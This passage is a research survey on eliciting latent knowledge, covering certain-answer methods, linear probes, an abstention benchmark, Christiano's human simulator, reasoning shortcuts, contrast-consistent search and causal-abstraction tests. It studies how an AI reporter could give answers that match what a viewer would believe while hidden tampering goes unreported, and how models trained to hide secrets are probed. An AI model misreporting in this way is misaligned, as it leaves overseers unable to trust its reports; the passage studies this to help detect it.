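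Matrices turn this into a general test. Let each row of S count the words in one training question, let the same row of T count the predicates in its translation, and let M have a row for each word that counts the predicates it contributes. A mapping fits the examples exactly when

SM = T

Suppose for now that the entries of M can be any real numbers. Khani and colleagues prove that a question x is then safe if and only if it lies in the *row space* of S, which means one can form x by adding and subtracting multiples of the training questions.

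If x = αᵀS for some list of coefficients α, then xM = αᵀSM = αᵀT for every consistent M. The right side doesn't depend on M, so all consistent mappings give the same answer for x. In the example, the coefficients are 1 for cities in Ohio, −1 for cities in Iowa and 1 for area of Iowa. Conversely, if x lies outside the row space of S, there is a vector b with Sb = 0 but xb ≠ 0. Adding a nonzero multiple of b to a column of M changes xM but not SM, so consistent mappings can give different answers for x.

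Real words contribute whole numbers of predicates, never negative ones. Allowing other values adds mappings to C and shrinks F, so the program outputs "don't know" more often, but its answers remain correct. With whole numbers, one can test a question by solving two optimization problems, which may be slow. If fractions are allowed but negative numbers are not, it is enough to compare a mapping M₁ from the interior of the consistent set with a random consistent mapping M₂ from a small ball around M₁. If xM₁ = xM₂, then x is safe with probability 1, because when x is unsafe, the mappings that agree with M₁ on x form a slice of lower dimension, like a line in a plane, and a random point almost never lands on it.

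The two mappings being compared must be drawn at random from all those that fit the examples. Two probes from similar training runs may agree because the training method biased both in the same way, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about the other mappings that fit.

### What this implies for linear probes

The published row-space theorem applies directly to a linear probe that outputs a number, with activations replacing the word counts in S. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and researchers have labelled 1,000 examples. The row space has at most 1,000 dimensions, so a new vector of activations will almost always have some part outside it, however small. When it does, we can choose any number and find a linear probe that fits all 1,000 labels perfectly and returns that number for the new input. Training selects one probe using a further criterion, such as small weights,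 and the labels alone don't justify that criterion.

With 4,096 linearly independent examples, at most one linear probe fits. If the true mapping is linear, that probe's answers can be trusted on every input, including scenes unlike anything in training. But the extra examples don't test whether the mapping is linear if a probe can fit any labels on them.

The condition is less strict for a yes-or-no probe, because two probes give the same answer whenever their numbers fall on the same side of the threshold. A "yes" is guaranteed if no linear probe can fit all the examples and also give "no" for the new case.

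Active learning can reduce the amount of labelling required. Khani and colleagues request a label only if the new question lies outside the row space of those already labelled, because any other label would add no information under the linear assumption. In their experiment, this halved the number of labels needed to reach the same coverage.

### Wrong labels and real questions

A single wrong label can exclude the true mapping from C. If one knows that the training translations contain at most k wrongly added or missing predicates in total, one can replace SM = T with

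‖SM − T‖₁ ≤ k

The left side adds up the sizes of all the discrepancies. The true mapping meets this weaker condition, so the guarantee still holds, but more mappings qualify and fewer questions are safe. If fractions are allowed, the method usually fails. When a mapping's total discrepancy is below the allowance, every sufficiently small change to that mapping is also acceptable, so no question gets the same answer from every acceptable mapping.

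Khani and colleagues therefore suggest cleaning the data first. For each example, they test whether the other examples, allowing for up to k mistakes, already determine its translation. They discard the examples that fail this test and apply the exact method to the rest. The guarantee now depends on k, because setting it too low may exclude the true mapping without anyone noticing.

On artificial data, where the true mapping was in the family of mappings, the program made no errors, even with corrupted labels or training examples chosen to cause errors. Another method fitted a single mapping by least squares and answered when its output was close to whole numbers. It made errors on some of the same data.

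Khani and colleagues also tried GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about United States geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The assumption that each word makes a fixed contribution is false here, because "largest" means longest in "largest river" and biggest in "largest city". They made the assumption more plausible by using pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. They also merged two predicates and removed training examples that didn't fit.

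All the program's answers were correct. It recovered the predicates for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of those, the predicates fit together into a full query in only one compatible way, so the program fully translated 59% of the questions. The best system at the time answered far more, with 91.1% precision and recall, but without a guarantee. The unanimity method had no guarantee on GeoQuery either, because its assumption was false there, so its 100% precision is a good experimental result on 280 questions.

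Allowing negative numbers in M improved the results, although it was meant only as a convenience. In GeoQuery, one predicate occurs in every translation except those of questions with a proper noun. Only a mapping with negative numbers can represent this, by adding the predicate for every question and subtracting it for each proper noun. The larger family of mappings left fewer questions safe to answer, but it came closer to including the true mapping, and that gain outweighed the loss.

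### When the true mapping is not in the family

The proof of 100% precision uses the assumption about the family only once, to conclude that M* belongs to C. Without it, unanimity shows only that the candidates share an answer, and they can share a wrong one. The word "largest" is enough to produce such a case. Suppose these are the training examples:

| Question | Predicates |
|---|---|
| largest river | longest, river |
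| river | river |
| city | city |

With single words as the units, "largest city" equals "largest river" minus "river" plus "city", so every mapping consistent with the examples translates it as {longest, city}. The correct translation is {biggest, city}. The program therefore gives a wrong answer even though all the mappings agree, and comparing more mappings from the same family would not expose the error.

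Another example can expose it. If we add "largest city" with its correct translation, no mapping in the family fits all four examples, so C is empty. EIRENE performs this kind of check. In one example from its description, a designer first shows that a doctor's name belongs in the second column of the physician table, then adds an example with a patient's number in that column. The program reports that no GLAV mapping fits and displays the two conflicting examples. *Fitting Horn DL Ontologies to ABox and Query Examples* (2026) studies the corresponding problem for ontologies, which are sets of background rules. Given databases paired with queries that should or shouldn't follow from them, the task is to decide whether any set of rules in a given language fits. A variant also requires the rules to be consistent with the data in every example, since rules that contradict the data would make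 every query follow.

Such a check can reject a family but never confirm one. In the example with "largest", the family passed until somebody added the one question it couldn't handle. If people can't label the scenes where a probe's family fails, the family will pass the check and the probe will still be wrong in those scenes.

A larger family is more likely to contain the truth, but it can leave fewer safe questions. If every function from questions to translations is a candidate, the family certainly contains the truth, but only the questions in the training data are safe, because candidates that fit the data disagree on every other question. Guarantees about new cases always come from restricting the family, so someone has to defend the restriction on other grounds. For a network, the defense might be evidence about how it computes its answers, which labels alone don't provide.

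### Whether language models notice that examples leave a question open

A verbalizer is a language model, so we might hope it can detect when the evidence allows several translations. *SILICA* (Xu and Guan, November 2026) tests a simpler version of this ability with a benchmark of small invented languages. Each prompt states exactly which languages are possible, so the model doesn't have to guess the family of languages.

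A language has eight features with two settings each, such as which of two nouns means "fox" and whether sentences start with the subject or the verb, so there are 256 possible languages. A logical condition in the prompt reduces these to 128, and three dictionary entries each halve the number, leaving 16. The model must then answer a question about the language if the answer is the same in all 16 remaining languages, and abstain otherwise.

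In one case, the entries define "pudo" as red, "levu" as see and "reze" as dog, which leaves 16 possible languages. "Helu" means fox in all 16, so a model asked for its meaning should answer. Eight of the languages put the subject first and eight put the verb first, so a model asked about word order should abstain. Every set of evidence comes with one question the model should answer and one on which it should abstain. The amount of evidence is always the same, so a model can't use it to decide whether to answer.

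The benchmark contains 12,288 prompts. A conventional program that read only the prompts solved all of them, so they contain enough information. Xu and Guan gave 1,536 of them to eight models with up to 32 billion parameters, which had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Four of the models, all from the Qwen2.5 series, followed the reply format reliably enough to assess:

| Model | Answered when the evidence settled the question | Answered when it did not | Correct, when it answered a settled question |
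|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.5% | 99.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 2.5% | 52.2% |

Guessing would get half the answers right. The larger models abstained more often, but no more often when they should have abstained than when they should have answered. On a test with mostly open questions, the 32B model would have looked appropriately cautious, even though its abstentions had almost nothing to do with the evidence.

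Written reasoning helped one much larger model. Qwen3-235B, which wrote about 5,400 tokens per prompt, answered settled questions 43 percentage points more often than open ones, and 87.8% of its answers to settled questions were correct. With reasoning switched off, it did no better than the other models. Even with reasoning, it solved all eight related prompts in only 11 of 192 groups. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote nearly as much but hardly improved. The 14B and 32B models also hardly improved when Xu and Guan let them write notes before replying.

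Checking every language takes thousands of small operations, but a shortcut for deciding whether to answer takes at most four logical operations on three bits that follow from the dictionary entries. Telling the 14B and 32B models about the shortcut changed how often they answered, but they still didn't distinguish settled questions from open ones, so the amount of logic wasn't the difficulty.

These are open models, some of them two years old, and the study doesn't include the strongest commercial models of 2026. Xu and Guan also limit their claims to their artificial languages. But a verbalizer's task is harder in one respect, because it has no list of the possible mappings. Where such a list exists, a separate program can compare the mappings and withhold the verbalizer's answer if they disagree, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment.

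## Wrong mappings that fit every example

In the SmartVault example, one mapping that fits the labels makes almost no use of what the predictor has learned. A reporter can take only the predicted video from the predictor and answer with what a person would conclude from watching it. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the *human simulator* and the intended one the *direct translator*. They imagine that a weak AI operates the vault during training, so people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is obvious. The two reporters therefore give identical answers until a stronger AI finds a plan whose real effects don't show on the video.

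If the reporter is a human simulator, the vault's search procedure would tend to select tampering, because a covered camera can show a perfectly safe diamond at every moment, while real security may never produce such perfect footage.

### The indirect map

Christiano describes the human simulator in terms of the human and machine world models. The intended map c goes straight from machine trajectories to human ones. The indirect map c* goes by way of the video:

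c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Here O′(s′) is the video that the machine trajectory s′ would produce, and the right side is the probability a person would give to each human trajectory s after watching that video.

Let REAL′ be a machine trajectory in which the diamond stays on the pedestal, and FAKE′ one in which a thief takes it and hangs a picture of it in front of the camera. Suppose that both produce the same video ω. The intended map sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, but

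c*(REAL′) = P(s | O(s) = ω) = c*(FAKE′)

If a person thinks one in a thousand such videos is faked, c* gives REAL a probability of 99.9% in both cases, which is nearly right for REAL′ but badly wrong for FAKE′.

| Machine trajectory | What the video shows | c | c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | In place | In place |
| A thief takes it in plain view | The theft | Stolen | Stolen |
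| A thief takes it behind a well-hung picture | The diamond | Stolen, camera covered | In place |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked picture | The diamond and the edge of a frame | Stolen, camera covered | Stolen, camera covered |

The maps also differ when the video is accurate but incomplete. If the predictor has inferred from a shadow that somebody is in the corridor, c reports a person there, while c* may report only a probability. A scoring rule that rewarded correct and confident answers would then favour c, provided people later found out who was there. But Christiano points out that a reporter would score even higher if it predicted what people will later see and gave the answer they would then rate best. He thinks such a reporter is about as simple as c*.

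### Which map is simpler

Christiano's worry is that training favours simple functions and that c* may be simpler than c.

Both reporters need the machine's world model and the function that turns human trajectories into answers. The direct translator also needs c, while the human simulator also needs the human world model. Neither of these extra components has to be specified from scratch. The two world models describe the same world, so knowing one makes the other shorter to describe, and c together with the machine's model largely determines the human's.

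Christiano gives a reason to expect c to be longer. People may have acquired their world model through something like a search for simple models that predict well. If so, a learning process with the same bias can describe that model very briefly. There is no similar reason to expect it to describe c briefly, since c links two models that developed separately.

Even a small difference in description length could determine which map is learned. Suppose the learning process gives a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ to a function with an n-bit description. If c* is 20 bits shorter than c, it starts out about a million times more probable. More labels from scenes that people understand don't change this ratio, because both maps predict them equally well. Neural network training only roughly resembles such a prior, so the calculation illustrates the worry but doesn't establish it.

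Christiano himself calls the argument shaky, because specifying c might be an efficient way to specify the human model. In that case, including c would save at least as much length as it adds. He recommends working through specific examples to check that the problem is real.

Mistakes by the people who label the scenes make the problem worse, because the human simulator can reproduce them but the direct translator can't. Friedl and colleagues consider systems that give the best possible answers, judged by their training feedback, under every change to their environment. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn, every such system copies the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

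Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. The system may learn to predict whether a program is correct, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training strategy selects systems only by their training performance, it may produce the one that copies the engineer.

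The theorem depends heavily on that indifference. It shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't cover strategies that examine the system's internals as well as its behaviour. Christiano tries to predict whether training would favour honesty or dishonesty with an argument about simplicity, which has much weaker support than the theorem.

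### Ways to favour the intended map

Christiano suggests several remedies but has not been able to turn any of them into a working algorithm. One relies on small changes. If the thief's picture slips gradually out of position, the translation under c also changes gradually, but the translation under c* jumps from "in place" to "stolen, camera covered" when the frame comes into view.

To make this a condition on c, take changes t that people can describe in words, such as "shift anything hanging in front of the camera". Let f(t, s) be the human trajectory s after the change, and f′(t, s′) the machine trajectory s′ after it. Then require

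c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

Changing and then translating must give the same result as translating and then changing. For FAKE′, the intended map passes this test, because both orders give a stolen diamond and a crooked picture. The indirect map fails. If we make the change first, the frame shows and a viewer infers the theft. If we translate first, we get REAL, and the change has no effect because nothing hangs in front of the camera there.

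The difficulty is that nobody has labels for what "shift the picture" means inside the machine's trajectories, so training has to learn f′ together with c. Training could learn an f′ that merely leads to a video a person would expect after the change. Applied to FAKE′, this f′ would leave the video unchanged, because the person believes there is no picture to shift. Then c* would satisfy the condition as well.

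Another remedy is to make the observations harder to describe. The human simulator has to include O, the relation between events and what people observe. If AI assistants designed increasingly ingenious sensors, O might become harder to specify than c. But people would need to ask the assistants what the readings meant, which raises the original problem again. The sensors might also just be more and smaller cameras, which the simulator could cover with a simple upper limit on what they can detect. Christiano guesses that the approach would either work completely, because nobody could fool the sensors, or give c only a modest advantage.

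A third possibility is to write c in a form that people can at least partly read, since its outputs are human concepts. People could then inspect the mapping as well as its answers. Christiano also suggests using the fact that c exists because both world models describe the same real world. A learner might go from the machine's trajectory up to that world and then down to the human trajectory, without going through the video. If the learner had to settle on c before knowing what either side would observe, the indirect map through the video would lose much of its advantage.

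### Cheap truth

From a logician's point of view, there are many rivals besides c*, the one these remedies mainly address. We can treat the labels as a set of sentences Γ that the teacher asserts. Training searches for an *interpretation*, a dictionary that assigns some part of the predictor's state to each human word, under which all the sentences in Γ are true. Logicians call truth under an interpretation *model-theoretic truth*. It is easy to achieve here because training can choose the dictionary to suit the sentences.

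A standard construction from logic produces a wrong dictionary that fits every example. We start with the intended dictionary and swap the diamond with an egg throughout. "The diamond" now refers to the egg, and "is on the pedestal" is now true of the egg exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal. If we adjust every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.

That swap is harmless because it also preserves the answers to new questions. The dangerous dictionaries make Γ true but change some of those answers. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if Γ doesn't logically imply a sentence, some interpretation makes everything in Γ true and that sentence false. So if every interpretation were allowed, the certain answers would be just the logical consequences of what the teacher had already said, and the predictor would contribute nothing.

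Real training restricts the interpretation because the same simple dictionary has to work for many machine states, and one that translates eggs as diamonds will usually fail after enough labels. A powerful reporter could avoid this restriction by making a new dictionary for each scene. It would predict the teacher's answer, then find an interpretation of the state that makes that answer true. Its answers would be the same as the human simulator's, although each would count as a "true" translation under some dictionary.

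One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability researchers. They would explain what particular parts of the network represent, and the reporter would learn to extend their methods to the rest. They could also record when each of the network's concepts first forms during training. This would give the reporter evidence about the network's structure as well as about the vault. However, the reporter would also learn the researchers' mistakes, and the proposal requires much better interpretability methods than researchers have had.

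### Reasoning shortcuts

Research on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, has produced exact results about a closely related failure. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys these results. In the systems it describes, a network f extracts concepts from an input, and a fixed rule β computes a label from those concepts. Training usually checks only whether the label is correct.

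Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop whenever it should. But if someone reuses this network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians. The survey uses the term *reasoning shortcut* for cases where a network gets the labels right but the concepts wrong.

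The theory asks whether unlimited data would force f to equal the correct reading f*. One theorem is that f fits the data as well as possible exactly when β applied to f gives the same labels as the true rule applied to f*. If β gives the same label to two different combinations of concepts, f can therefore confuse them at no cost. More formally, let α take each true combination g to the combination that the network reports. When each input has one correct reading and each reading one label, α is a shortcut if it differs from the identity and

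β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Suppose an alarm follows the XOR rule, sounding when exactly one of two doors is open. A network sees pictures of the doors and has to learn which are open from the alarm alone. With 1 for open and 0 for closed, the alarm is silent for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and sounds for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The network fits every label if it reports each silent combination as either of the silent ones, which can be done in 2² = 4 ways, and each sounding combination as either of the sounding ones, which can also be done in 4 ways. So 4 × 4 = 16 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from true to reported combinations fit every label, and 15 of them are shortcuts, since they misreport at least one combination. In general, if all combinations occur in the data, a label shared by M of them multiplies the number of fitting maps by Mᴹ.

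Now suppose that the network has to read each door separately and in the same way. Only four deterministic maps on {0, 1} remain:

| How the network reads a door | Alarm computed for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | Fits the labels 0, 1, 1, 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Open as closed and closed as open | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Always closed | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Always open | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |

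Adding more pictures can't rule out the flipped reading, because it gives the right label for every combination. But a single picture labeled "this door is open" rules it out. Replacing the alarm with a counter of open doors would also rule it out, because the flipped reading gives 0 when both are open.

A theorem also guarantees that, if there are no deterministic shortcuts and β meets a further condition, every system that fits the data as well as possible identifies the concepts correctly on inputs like those in training. The condition excludes rules that make some label more probable when the network divides its probability between combinations with different labels. Common probabilistic systems meet this condition.

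The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the range of the training data, the training objective and the family of networks. Another of the survey's examples illustrates the first two factors. A network has to learn to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could satisfy both sums by reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data leaves only the correct reading.

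Giving the product of each original pair as well as its sum would still allow the network to swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, although Marconato and colleagues suggest it would also be enough. The swaps remain possible because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits. A third label for whether the first digit is larger would exclude them.

The objective can also be changed to require that the network be able to reconstruct the picture from the concepts it reports. This prevents it from merging two digits into one, but it can still swap them. The flipped reading of the doors would also meet this requirement.

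In ELK, people label the concepts directly, so the rule causes no ambiguity, but the labelled data doesn't cover every case. Marconato and colleagues also count a map as a shortcut if it is correct for every combination in training and wrong for others. c* is such a map, because the labelled scenes include no hidden tampering. Marconato and colleagues note that concept labels may have to cover every combination unless something restricts the network. Their theorems don't cover a reporter that reads another network's state, so this is an analogy.

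If the shortcuts can't all be removed, a system can still reveal where they are. A method called bears trains an ensemble of networks, usually 5 to 10, that fit the labels but differ as much as possible, and averages their reports. The average is uncertain for concepts on which the networks disagree. This resembles the unanimity principle, but has the advantage of searching for mappings that disagree instead of relying on separate training runs to find them. For the vault, one could include a human simulator in the ensemble, and its disagreement with the other reporters would warn of hidden tampering. This works only if at least one of the others translates the predictor's actual state.

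Reporting uncertainty separately for each concept can create a new error. Suppose the alarm is sounding, and the correct and flipped readings disagree about which door is open. Averaging them gives each door a 50% chance of being open. If we then treat the doors as independent, we get a 25% chance that both are open, which the alarm rules out. The translator should report that exactly one door is open and that it could be either.

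### Consistency without labels

If labels can't separate the mappings, the logical relations between answers might help. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2022 with *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a probe without any labels. For each question, it uses the activations from two statements, x⁺ with the answer yes and x⁻ with the answer no. The probe p gives each statement a probability of being true, and training minimizes the average of

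(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when the probe gives one of the statements a probability of 0, which keeps it from giving every statement 50%. The hope was that few features of the activations other than truth would behave this way.

A probe that swaps true and false throughout is just as consistent as the correct one, like the flipped reading of the doors. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the correct probe has far more rivals than this. Any yes-or-no feature h of questions, with values 1 and 0, gives a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. The feature could be whether the question has an even number of words. It could also be whether a person who saw the video would answer yes, which means the human simulator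 has zero loss too.

A simple probe can't necessarily compute every such h from the activations, so the proof doesn't show that training will find a bad one. But Farquhar and colleagues also found in experiments that methods of this kind tend to pick out the most prominent feature, which need not be knowledge. Consistency is still useful for rejecting mappings, because a reporter that outputs both "the diamond is in the vault" and "the vault is empty" must be wrong about at least one of them.

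### Work since 2022

In November 2022, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set the narrower goal of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which tampering makes it appear to stay. This avoids translating the whole world model but still requires an efficient way to tell the two cases apart. If none exists, training can't find one, even if it rewards honest answers.

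Much of the recent experimental work uses models with a known secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to hide a secret word, then recovered it from the model's internals. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into guesses about the next word, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Conmy, Cywiński and Marks (2025), in *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, extended the approach to three kinds of secret: a word, an instruction and the user's gender. They judged each technique by whether it helped another language model, acting as auditor, guess the secret. Some techniques used the model's internal states and others only its outputs.

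Unlike in the vault, the researchers in these experiments know the right answer and can measure success. But each secret is already a human concept, and the model conceals it because of its training. The experiments therefore test whether a method can overcome concealment, and provide little evidence about whether it would select c over c* when the machine's concepts are unfamiliar. In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) also examine the model's internal mechanisms, and argue that contrast-consistent search and similar methods struggle with complex multi-step reasoning.

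### The case for finding the intended map anyway

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would work. The predictor must already represent what is happening, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate that representation directly.

By Christiano's comparison of lengths, this would be true if the machine has a single variable for the diamond's location. The part of c that concerns the diamond is then very short, since the reporter only has to copy the variable, whereas the human simulator would still need a way to infer the location from a video as a person would. So if human concepts are also convenient for the machine, as research on natural latents suggests they may be, training could find the intended mapping without a special remedy.

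Marconato and colleagues also see hope in training on huge numbers of captioned images. Models trained this way probably have to keep basic concepts such as colour and shape apart, so the training may act like concept labels and many simultaneous tasks. But they report that models that handle images and text can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. They also report that language models asked to invent concepts and programs for a task have sometimes solved it accurately with concepts that didn't mean what their names implied.

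Yoshua Bengio is more optimistic. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he says he is convinced that people can build machines that understand the world very well and are completely trustworthy. He proposes separating understanding from agency, which humans can't do in themselves. A system without goals of its own would have no motive to deceive, but it could still learn the wrong mapping. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and others have proposed.

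Even if the model represents human concepts in a convenient form, that may not be enough to favour c either. Modelling people as well as diamonds helps a predictor trained on human writing. The predictor may already represent what a viewer would believe about a scene, in which case the human simulator also needs to do little more than copy a variable.

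## Translators powerful enough to supply the answer themselves

A human simulator works out its answers from the video. A more powerful translator could get its answers largely from its own weights and need very little from the machine state. Suppose we replace the SmartVault's predictor with a network of the same size whose weights are random. The network's activations are then a scrambled copy of the video. A large enough translator could learn to unscramble them, work out where the diamond is and answer correctly. Someone who saw only the translator's accuracy might conclude that the random network had a concept of diamonds.

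A translator's accuracy shows only that information can be recovered from the network, so researchers also intervene on the network. They change the part that supposedly holds a concept and check whether the output changes to match.

### Interchange interventions

The usual framework for such tests is *causal abstraction*. It compares a network with an *algorithm*, here a short list of variables with rules for computing each one from earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Christiano proposed a similar condition for the map c, that making a change and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then making the change.

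*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a task called indirect object identification. A language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and has to continue the sentence "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". One possible algorithm has a single inner variable, V, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm uses V to output the other person's name.

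An *interchange intervention* tests whether the network contains V:

1. Take the text about Juana and Kristi as the base, where V is "second". As the source, take a text in which Tom and Ann find something and Tom is the giver, so V is "first".
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give V its value from the source. The algorithm now outputs "Kristi".
3. Run the network on both texts and record its activations at one layer.
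4. Apply an *alignment map* φ to both sets of activations. This is a reversible function that rewrites the activations as an equal number of new coordinates, some of which belong to V.
5. Replace V's coordinates in the base with those from the source, apply φ⁻¹ to get activations again, and run the rest of the network.
6. Check whether the network also outputs "Kristi".

The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually find φ by training it to maximize this accuracy. Most have allowed only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

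### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that without a restriction on φ, the test excludes nothing. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer (*input-injectivity*).
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that produce it (*output-surjectivity*).
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
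- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map with perfect accuracy, regardless of how the network actually solves the task. Roughly, input-injectivity means the activations identify the input, so φ can look up the input, compute V itself and put the result in V's coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ must turn the mixed coordinates back into activations. Output-surjectivity guarantees that some activations produce the output the algorithm requires, and φ⁻¹ can return those.

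The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy input-injectivity, and transformers are the usual architecture of language models. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory when a model has a large vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because proving that a map exists doesn't show that training will find it. They compared linear maps with non-linear ones built from reversible neural networks of various sizes. In the first task, *hierarchical equality*, a small network receives four vectors and must determine whether the first two are equal exactly when the last two are. With linear maps, the variables for the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. This difference vanished with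 non-linear maps, so the linear result alone doesn't show where the network stores the variables. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80%.

They also tested indirect object identification on Pythia, a series of open language models, using sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. But with a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100%. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they don't solve the task, so the experiment goes further than the proof in this respect.

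Simpler maps were enough once models were trained. The largest model began to master the task at about training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored almost 100% before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the simplest map that works shows how much of the task the network does itself, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

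In another test, the maps had low accuracy on names that were not in their training data. They had evidently learned something about particular names, not just where the model represents V.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss whatever the network encodes in other ways, but if we allow all maps, a successful translation is not evidence of what the network encodes. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. Choosing a family of mappings for the unanimity principle involved a similar trade-off.

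### Many explanations of one small network

Simple maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, the rule for an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two doors is open. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every possible explanation.

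The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that can perform the task on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as "and" or "or", with one range of activations standing for 0 and another for 1. They counted a reading as valid only if the gates' values followed from one another as the algorithm requires. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

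Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate results. XOR can be computed as "at least one door is open, and not both", or as "the first is open and the second is not, or the reverse". They count 56 such formulas of a suitable size. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

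Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the rest of the network, and it remains unknown how far the problem extends to large language models.

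We can apply the idea of certain answers here, although Méloux and colleagues do not. Under every explanation, the output is 1 when exactly one door is open, so that answer is safe. "The network first works out whether at least one door is open" is true under some explanations and false under others, so the answer depends on which explanation we choose. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But it matters in ELK, where people ask about the network's internal state because they can't rely on its output.

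### Verbalizers with knowledge of their own

A verbalizer is a language model that has learned a great deal about the world, so it can also supply facts itself. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) devised three tests of whether a verbalizer's answers come from the model under study, the *target*. They examined LIT, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA data, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a prompt and has a verbalizer complete it without being trained for the task. In the main tests, the target and verbalizer were copies of the same eight-billion-parameter model.

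In the first test, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model each question and the target's input text, but no activations. The questions came from earlier evaluations of verbalizers and covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama 3, this text-only baseline answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as LIT. Patchscopes scored 38%, even though it got credit if any of its many outputs contained the answer. On another model, Ministral, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

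Despite these results, LIT must use the activations at least to identify which country the text mentions, because it isn't given the text. But once it has "United States", it can supply "dollar" itself.

In the second test, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama 3 answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question and worse on the two about athletes. A verbalizer could therefore answer many of these questions by recovering the text and then using facts stored in its own weights, though the test doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

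The third test planted knowledge that only the target had. Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and trained the target on these. In one version, each person's attributes fit the associations of their name. In a second, the attributes were shuffled among the people, and in a third, both names and attributes were pure fantasy. These are the results for each person's country:

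| Invented people | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Names and attributes pure fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's 0.72 looks like good evidence of reading only if the other rows are ignored. When the target had learned the shuffled attributes, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was guessing from the names. In the fantasy version, both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts.

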